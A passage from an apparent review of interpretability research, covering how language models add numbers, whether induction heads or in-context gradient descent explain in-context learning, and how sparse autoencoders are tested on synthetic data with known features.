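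Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The other layers kept working, so this doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. They also think they missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they did not analyse how the model converts a sum into a month.

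### Do the accounts conflict?

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they cannot show whether language models use a clock or a collection of rules. The 96% in Nikankin and colleagues' study is the performance that remains when only the circuit is working, whatever its parts compute, and the 91% is the share of neurons that match a rule. The 75% in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study is the performance that remains when formulas replace the neurons' real inputs.

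Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and its activity also repeats with period 10. Both descriptions fit the 28 neurons in Llama. Each responds to its own pattern of inputs, as a heuristic would, and the outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle. For 18 + 4 on the circle of period 5, that position is 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Similarly, Claude's last-digit path computes the sum's position on a circle of period 10, while its approximate path estimates the sum's size.

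Llama's neurons also provide a clue about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each neuron in its MLPs multiplies two values. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one value from the starting point and the other from the number of steps. The Clock requires this kind of multiplication, while the Pizza does not. But none of the neurons divided the inputs this way in ordinary addition, and nobody has directly tested whether Llama uses the Clock or the Pizza.

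Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure covers all inputs. A wave of period 100 that is high for results between 150 and 180 is also high between 250 and 280, whereas a rule for the first range applies only there. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums stopped at 198, while Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000, so their results do not show which description is better for larger numbers. Researchers could fit the wave formulas to neurons' activity on small sums and then check whether the formulas predict the same neurons' activity on larger ones. Models may use both waves and range rules. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that compact general mechanisms and cruder heuristics coexist in language models, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task.

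### Which parts of the toy finding survived

The periodic representation of numbers found in the toy model also appears in language models. Interventions support this in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and probes support it in models with up to 671 billion. The details differ, however, because the periods in language models follow the decimal system, whereas the toy model's frequencies had no special relation to decimal numbers.

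Periodic representations in language models also have a different cause from those in the toy network, which had to learn remainders because its task consisted of nothing else. Fu and colleagues changed the training text of a language model to find out where its periodic representations come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but probe accuracy fell to chance. Moving whole sequences of numbers into unrelated passages also reduced probe accuracy considerably. The usable part of the representation therefore depends on how numbers occur with words and with one another. The explanation from the toy network does hold when the task is similar. Circular representations formed in models trained only on addition with answers several tokens long, where each output token is a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer fitted in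 one token, whether they formed depended on the optimisation procedure.

In the closest test so far, Llama-3.1-8B did not use the toy network's one-step modular algorithm. It does not add by rotating around its circle of months, although that would have been a reasonable prediction from the toy network and the presence of the circle. In Oliver and colleagues' terms, finding the circle is not a sensitive test, because the circle would be there whether or not the model used it to add. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so it may have had no modular method to use.

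It is unknown whether any of this describes current frontier models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only commercial model whose arithmetic these researchers traced, and it was a lightweight one. How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter as much as its size. Gemma-2-9B, for example, reads each digit as a separate token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that such a model must take further steps to combine the digits.

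## In-context learning: induction heads and the gradient-descent account

A language model can often learn a task from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", it will probably continue with "maison". Researchers call this in-context learning, and studies of toy networks have produced two well-known explanations of it. One is that attention heads copy whatever followed the same token earlier. The other is that the model runs a version of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, within its activations.

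Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which they measure as accuracy on a task after a few worked examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term more broadly. Later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict than earlier ones, so the paper measures how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

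### An induction circuit on a repeated string

The circuit that completes a repeated "Mr D" with "urs" in a toy language model is an induction circuit. Barez and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the string ABCAB, in which each letter stands for a token. If the pattern repeats, the next token is C. The circuit predicts it with two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector at C now contains the information that B came before.
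2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query at the final B that matches any position preceded by B. The key at C matches, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies the identity of C to the final position, which raises the logit of C as the next token.

The circuit works whatever A, B and C are, including in random strings that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and measuring how much each head attends from a token in the copy to the token that came after it the first time. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to raise the logit of the token it attends to.

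An ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head, because a key can contain information about the preceding token only if an earlier layer put it there. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions. One-layer networks, which had gained little from context, then developed in-context learning, and deeper networks developed it earlier in training.

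A different circuit can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on that position, and that the induction head then attends to the position after it. We therefore can't tell which of these circuits a head belongs to just from its ability to copy repeated strings.

### Evidence that weakens with size

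Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer networks to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed during the same period. The difference between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. The difference then stayed near 0.4 for the rest of training, and was similar in small and large models.

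From this, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, if one includes heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They graded their own evidence by type of model:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
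| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from ablation, which means removing a head and measuring what changes. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all in-context learning, but the researchers had no ablations for their largest models.

Ablations are harder to interpret in networks with MLPs, because in-context learning can also come from heads and MLPs working together. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head from Pythia-70M lowered a score for copying from context by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. All eight small models in that study had a head with an induction score of at least 0.87 out of 1 (a random head scores about 0.01), but the models with the highest induction scores did not reliably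 gain the most from context.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model met their definition of an induction head and also recognised categories. They gave the model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. Another induction head attended to the corresponding words in a translated sentence. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

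The shared timing is also inconclusive. Olsson and colleagues point out that a network may first learn to combine heads across layers during this period, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. For the large models, they had only about 15 checkpoints (copies saved during training), so they could not time the changes precisely. They advised caution in extrapolating across many orders of magnitude, but reported that none of their measurements showed a change of mechanism between small and large models.

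### The heads behind few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt found such a change when they measured few-shot accuracy in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs contain a compact representation of the task, such as "translate into French". Adding this representation to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

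"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model. To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten worked examples, which made the examples useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The top 2% of heads on this test did not overlap with the top 2% of induction heads in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. However, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

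This correlation had affected earlier ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, accuracy on 19 tasks fell by more than when they removed random heads, as in previous studies. But some of the removed heads also carried function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt report these effects as curves for 1% to 20% of heads removed, not as a single number.

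In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Researchers who studied only that model would have had good causal evidence that induction heads were important, but would have been wrong to extend that conclusion to the larger models.

The results were different for the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original claim therefore partly holds for the quantity it was about, and much of the apparent contradiction comes from using "in-context learning" to name two quantities. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the loss measure more than random heads did, which fits poorly with the strong causal evidence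 that Olsson and colleagues reported for small networks.

Copying may not be the only reason that later tokens are easier to predict. In a note on features and in-context learning in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the features active in English and French versions of the same paragraphs. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The overlap tended to be higher for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. For unrelated English and French sentences it tended to be lower for the last sentence, so features that merely track position are an unlikely explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as the text goes on. That could improve later predictions without induction heads, but they did not measure loss or remove any heads,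 and Anthropic presents the note as preliminary.

### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, or about 34 billion. Many of the strongest function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

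One possible explanation is that induction is a simpler mechanism from which the network develops a better one. Another is that these heads perform both functions, so their induction scores fall as their attention patterns become more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider the second less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also reduces accuracy substantially. They suggest removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads still develop.

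The ablations contradict the idea that induction heads are still the cause of few-shot learning in the fully trained models. Timing alone would have suggested that they are, because few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the heads appeared.

A model's reliance on induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, each of which applies 36 layers to its input. One was a standard model with 3 billion parameters. Another started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the third ran some of its layers several times. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, although function-vector heads remained important. The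 trend with size that Yin and Steinhardt found may therefore not hold for models built in other ways.

### What stays the same across sizes

Whether a circuit persists in a larger model depends on what counts as the same circuit. Trott lists five possible standards, called "axes of correspondence": function, depth, timing, connections to other parts, and region of weight space. Trott considers only function necessary, but argues from earlier studies that induction heads also match on depth, timing and connections.

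Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide evidence from the middle of the validation hierarchy. They tracked circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

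Timing was the most consistent property. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and heads that copy the correct name emerged between 2 and 8 billion. In Trott's experiment, previous-token attention, which is the first half of the induction circuit, rose at about the same time as the induction heads that depend on it. The rise followed almost the same curve across seeds of one model size (average correlation 0.99) and a similar curve across sizes (average 0.95).

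All the Pythia models learned from the same dataset, so the data could explain the shared timing. Tigges and colleagues suggest that networks learn patterns in order of how often they are useful, which would produce the same timing across models. But Olsson and colleagues found induction heads forming at a similar point in Anthropic's models, including some small ones trained on a different dataset.

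The algorithm for the name task was also fairly stable. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final group promotes "Mary". In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads in each step generally accounted for more than half of the effect that the researchers could attribute to that step, and those in the final step for more than 70%. However, the 160-million-parameter model did not use one of the types of head that detect repeated names. Heads that suppress repeated words also improved performance in the Pythia models but reduced it in the circuit that earlier researchers found in GPT-2.

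The positions of the heads were much less predictable. In Trott's 14-million-parameter networks, heads that attend to the previous token formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. Heads also changed function within a single training run. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names at about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the model still performed the task well. A claim about a particular head can therefore become false as the model continues to train.

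Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, and their heads can compensate for one another. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, compared changes in the heads' induction scores in two Pythia models. The scores mostly moved in the same direction in the 14-million-parameter model, but in the 160-million-parameter model some heads weakened considerably while others strengthened. If heads also compensate when researchers remove some of them, ablation would understate the importance of the removed heads. This might have hidden part of the induction heads' contribution in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, even though they removed up to a fifth of all heads.

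*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every example sum is one too high, so the model has to infer that it should add 1 to each answer. Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Llama-2 7B used mostly the same circuit. It includes "function induction" heads, which resemble induction heads but carry over an operation instead of a token. In Llama-2, the function induction heads were in layers 29 to 31, whereas the function-vector heads were all before layer 20. A version of induction may therefore support some few-shot tasks in larger models, even if the heads that copy tokens do not.

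Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can perform, and warned that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Few-shot learning covers many kinds of task, which may be one reason its mechanism changed with model size while the circuit for names did not.

### Gradient descent inside a toy transformer

The second explanation comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers on linear regression problems. Each training sequence contained ten examples, each pairing a list of ten random numbers, xᵢ, with an output, yᵢ = Wxᵢ. The network then had to predict the output for a new input, x_test. Every sequence used a new random W, so the network could find the answer only by using the examples.

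Gradient descent solves such a problem by starting with a guess for W and repeatedly changing it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If the first guess is zero, one step on N examples gives

ΔW = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

where η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. The prediction for the new input is then

ŷ = ΔW·x_test = (η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_test)

An attention head can compute the same sum, because it also adds up values, each weighted by comparing its key with the query. If the query is x_test, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the yᵢ, the output is the gradient-descent prediction up to a constant factor. This holds exactly only without the softmax, which normally makes the attention weights positive and sum to one.

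For example, suppose W is 2 and the examples are (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1). With η = 1, one step of gradient descent changes the guess for W from 0 to (2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5))/2 = 1.25, so the prediction for an input of 0.5 is 0.625. The attention head multiplies each example's input by the new input, 0.5, which gives weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted outputs are 1 and 0.25, and half their sum is also 0.625. The correct answer is 1, so further steps would improve the prediction.

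Von Oswald and colleagues showed that training finds this solution. A trained one-layer network without softmax made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate, even on inputs outside the training range. After they corrected for scale, the trained weights matched the weights they had derived by hand, and averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. This is strong evidence that the toy network makes its predictions by taking a gradient-descent step.

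Deeper networks outperformed ordinary gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at every layer. Networks with standard softmax attention matched gradient descent less closely. When each input and its output were separate tokens, the first of two layers apparently learned to merge them, and the second performed one step of gradient descent. This resembles an induction circuit, in which an earlier head also copies information between neighbouring tokens for a later head to use. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

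Their hypothesis covers transformers trained on any task of predicting the next element in a sequence, which includes language models, but they expected their findings "to only explain a limited part of a complex process". Results differ even among toy regression networks. According to a later review by Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found gradient descent only in smaller toy networks, while larger ones behaved more like exact least squares, which solves for the best-fitting weights W directly.

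### Tests on pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims: that a transformer can have weights that implement gradient descent on a given task, and that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The toy experiments support the first claim, and Shen and colleagues tested the second, mainly on LLaMA-7B.

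Shen and colleagues first tested whether the order of the examples matters. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, because it averages over the examples. But when they gave LLaMA eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than those of models trained on the same examples with two order-sensitive variants of gradient descent. This rules out exact equivalence between in-context learning and ordinary gradient descent. In-context learning could still be an approximate version, since a language model also represents each token's position and could weight the examples differently because of it.

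Next, they trained LLaMA on one to eight examples by gradient descent and compared it with the original model given the same examples in its prompt. The trained model generally did worse. Its accuracy on four text-classification datasets was between 36% and 49% with 8 examples, and between 65% and 75% with 512. It needed far more examples to match the original model's accuracy with a short prompt. The two models also favoured different output tokens, but this is weaker evidence because models trained by gradient descent with different settings also disagreed with one another.

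These experiments mostly test a broader claim than the toy result, namely that in-context learning is equivalent to retraining the language model itself. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network trains a small implicit model held in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to approximate this by training only the value matrix of a single layer and again found a gap, but they could not test every possible part of the network.

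They also compared LLaMA's weights with the hand-built solution, which would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero. Far fewer are close to zero. However, von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only the product of the two matrices matters. Rotating both in the same way leaves the product unchanged but fills them with non-zero numbers, so the lack of zeros is weak evidence against gradient descent.

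The assumption about training clearly fails for language models. Every training sequence in the toy experiments was the same type of in-context learning problem as the test, with examples in a fixed format followed by a question. Language models learn from ordinary text, where such sequences are rare and the model can often predict the next token from facts stored in its parameters.

An experiment by Kapl and colleagues shows that in-context learning can depend on whether labels change between training sequences. They trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters after seeing eight labelled examples. When they reassigned the labels in every sequence, the networks eventually learned from context almost perfectly. When each character kept the same label throughout training, in-context learning appeared early and then declined as the networks memorised the labels. Von Oswald's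 regression task resembles the first condition, because W, the mapping from inputs to targets, changes in every sequence. Natural text contains both changing and fixed associations. The experiment does not show whether the networks used gradient descent to learn from context in either condition.

Later work has not established that language models learn in context by gradient descent. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. They proved that attention with suitable weights can imitate a reinforcement-learning update, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention to an example was strongly correlated with its score. This fits their account, but a model could attend to high-scoring answers without performing such an update. Kapl and colleagues,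 including von Oswald, now describe the original finding as gradient-descent-like computation "in restricted regression settings".

The formula for the toy network suggests a more sensitive test. Researchers could give a language model a list of numerical inputs and outputs, change one output yᵢ slightly and measure the change in the model's answer. If the model performs one step of gradient descent, the change should be proportional to xᵢ·x_test. If it computes exact least squares, the change should also depend on the other inputs. If it copies an output from the list, its answer should change only when it copies yᵢ.

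## Sparse autoencoders tested on data with known answers

Researchers also use toy settings to decide which tools to trust. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so they test SAEs on artificial data with known features. They choose a set of feature directions, add a few of them together at random strengths to make each activation vector, and train an SAE on the vectors alone. They can then compare the directions the SAE found with the ones they chose.

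### Two kinds of score

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector x as x̂, a sum of dictionary directions dⱼ with strengths zⱼ. A latent is a direction together with its strength. Early designs kept most strengths at zero with the penalty λ‖z‖₁. Newer designs more directly control L0, the average number of latents active on an input. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages general features in the smallest subset.

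The usual measure of reconstruction is

Explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

where E stands for the average over inputs. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average vector. The recovery of a true feature fᵢ is its cosine similarity to the closest dictionary direction:

Recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ cos(fᵢ, dⱼ)

Researchers can measure explained variance on any network, but they can measure recovery only if they know the true features. On language models, they have to hope that high explained variance implies good recovery.

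### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and made each feature active with probability 0.625%, so 20 were active on average. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. Earlier tests on artificial data had typically used only about twice as many features as dimensions.

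BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. In a second version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as they probably are in language models. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

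A large dictionary can reconstruct vectors well without containing the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If we keep adding the direction that best fits the remainder, 20 directions can together account for roughly 90% of the squared length, even if none of them is a feature that produced the vector. SAEs of these four designs choose all their latents at once, which is less effective than choosing them one at a time, but training also adjusts the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for such alternative solutions.

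They argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated and theirs are independent. But the features in their toy model are also unusually crowded. A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) calculate that the figure would be below 0.1 for ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions. This crowding may cause some of the failure.

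### Random baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues next trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions that were partly random. One version kept its random initial dictionary directions throughout training (frozen decoder). Another kept the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent (frozen encoder). In a third, the dictionary directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their starting positions stayed at 0.8 or above (soft-frozen decoder). These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

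| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.5 is chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The researchers also had one language model describe each latent and another predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

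Korznikov and colleagues rightly conclude that good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found a model's features, but they overstate their results when they say the baselines "match" trained SAEs. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The soft-frozen baseline is also far from random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point.

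TopK's success on the toy data did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues therefore attribute that success to the simplified data. However, they rely on the same tests they had found unable to detect recovery, so TopK might recover more of Gemma's features than other designs without scoring higher. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) evaluates a newer method on 3,072 to 12,288 artificial features that are again independent and equally common, so its results may also depend on the simplified data.

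### Feature absorption and wrongly set sparsity

Toy models have been more useful for explaining how SAEs fail. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a second latent, specific to that word, was active instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, switching it off had no significant effect. Because of this effect, which they call feature absorption, a latent can look like a reliable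 detector and still miss cases for no obvious reason.

"A is for Absorption" reproduced feature absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. In absorption, the SAE latent for a general feature stays off on some inputs because the latent for a more specific feature also encodes the general one. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one was active only if another was, as "short" implies "starts with S", absorption appeared. The sparsity penalty favors absorption. If the dictionary directions have length 1, representing two such features separately, each at strength 1, gives a ‖z‖₁ penalty of 2. A single merged direction gives the same reconstruction at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Every language-model SAE the paper tested showed absorption, including hundreds of published ones.

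Chanin and colleagues had already seen absorption in a language model, so the toy model did not predict it. But the toy model does support their explanation of the cause, because absorption appeared when they changed only how the features occurred together.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used toy models to explain an earlier observation that SAEs with a low L0 did worse on practical tasks. The first toy had five features, of which two were active on average, and the SAE's L0 was set to 1.8. The SAE started at the correct solution, but training turned its latents into mixtures of correlated features. In a larger toy with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents reached a squared error of 2.73. An SAE with the true features and the same limit had an error of 4.88, so training for reconstruction favours the wrong answer.

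Under this explanation, latents that mix the same features should have more similar directions, which researchers can check without knowing the true features. In the larger toy model, the average similarity between directions was lowest at an L0 of 11, the correct value. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the latents predicted concepts best at an L0 near that value. Oliver and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before extrapolation. They want a proposed cause and confirmation of a further consequence of it in a setting closer to the intended use.

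The check is better at ruling out low L0 values than at finding the right one, because one of the Gemma curves is almost flat over a wide range. The study of first letters found the cleanest latents in Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 25 to 100, so the best value may depend on the SAE and the feature. If the correct L0 is closer to 200, many published SAEs are too sparse, since values below 100 are common even for large models.

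### A more realistic generator

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench combines several of these complications. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, "dog" and "bird" could both be children of "animal", but nothing is both a dog and a bird. There are also weaker correlations across the whole set, and a few features are active much more often than the rest. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because language models probably also have more features than any SAE has latents.

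The researchers report that SAEs trained on these data behave like SAEs trained on language models in five ways:

- Matryoshka SAEs have the best latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit whatever the earlier ones missed, have the best reconstruction but poor latents.
- Latents detect features less accurately than probes trained on labelled examples.
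- Raising L0 makes latents miss fewer cases but give more false alarms.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

The third result is the most informative about why SAEs fall short. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The best SAE scored about 0.88, while probes scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in a simple form, but the SAEs did not fully isolate it.

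SynthSAEBench also showed a new failure in Matching Pursuit SAEs. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well. The other designs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose directions one after another, a procedure that can reconstruct most of a vector from random directions, and more overlap gives it more ways to do so.

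Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the design and training of SAEs, not the assumption that features are directions. Their results show that SAEs fail even when that assumption is true. But the results cannot establish that it is true of language models, where flawed SAEs and a false assumption may both be problems.

### Calibration mistaken for validation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the five similarities as evidence that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, but the similarities are not an independent test, because much of the setup was calibration. All five were already known when they built the benchmark, and they included hierarchy and correlation because both were known to cause difficulties for SAEs. They matched the activations in size to those of Pythia-160M and judged the amount of overlap reasonable by comparing it with an estimate for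 Gemma-2-2B. They also adjusted the training settings of some SAEs to work well on the artificial data.

Still, the paper does not describe tuning the generator until the five behaviours appeared. The main ranking, with Matryoshka best on latents and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction, also held under different correlations, feature frequencies, feature strengths and tree depths. The similarities are therefore unlikely to depend on one lucky choice of settings.

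The training settings matter more. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka had the lowest average recovery, at 0.31 to 0.38, and TopK had the highest, at 0.64 to 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test TopK, ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the same benchmark, the reverse of what Korznikov and colleagues found.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how correlated or hierarchical they are, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in synthetic data. The Matching Pursuit result offers a better test of transfer because it goes beyond what was already known. Researchers could train Matching Pursuit SAEs on language models of different widths that were trained on the same text. If the result transfers, these SAEs should have a larger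 reconstruction advantage and worse latents on the narrower models.

### Checking the benchmarks themselves

SAEBench is a standard collection of tests for comparing SAEs for language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether these tests favour SAEs that recover more features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven values of L0, and built artificial versions of three tests. A rank correlation of 1 between test score and feature recovery would mean that a test ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 would mean that it ranks them in reverse order.

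Probing did fairly well, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to represent. But it often could not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. On single-feature tasks using 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 99%, even though average recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves related concepts intact. Its correlation with recovery was −0.03 at the standard setting. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether removing latents can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Its correlation with recovery was 0.65 at the standard setting of 10 removed latents, but −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting, an SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained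 SAEs.

Results from a real model, Gemma-2-2B, also count against the two tests. When 500 latents were removed, scores on both tests fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. These results don't depend on the assumptions behind SynthSAEBench, which Chanin co-wrote, so the case against the two tests is strong.

The evidence for trusting probing is weaker because it comes mainly from one artificial dataset. Results can change between versions of that dataset. The correlation for Spurious Correlation Removal at its standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across several variants. The artificial data also contain no text, so Chanin could not use them to check causal editing or the tests based on descriptions of latents.

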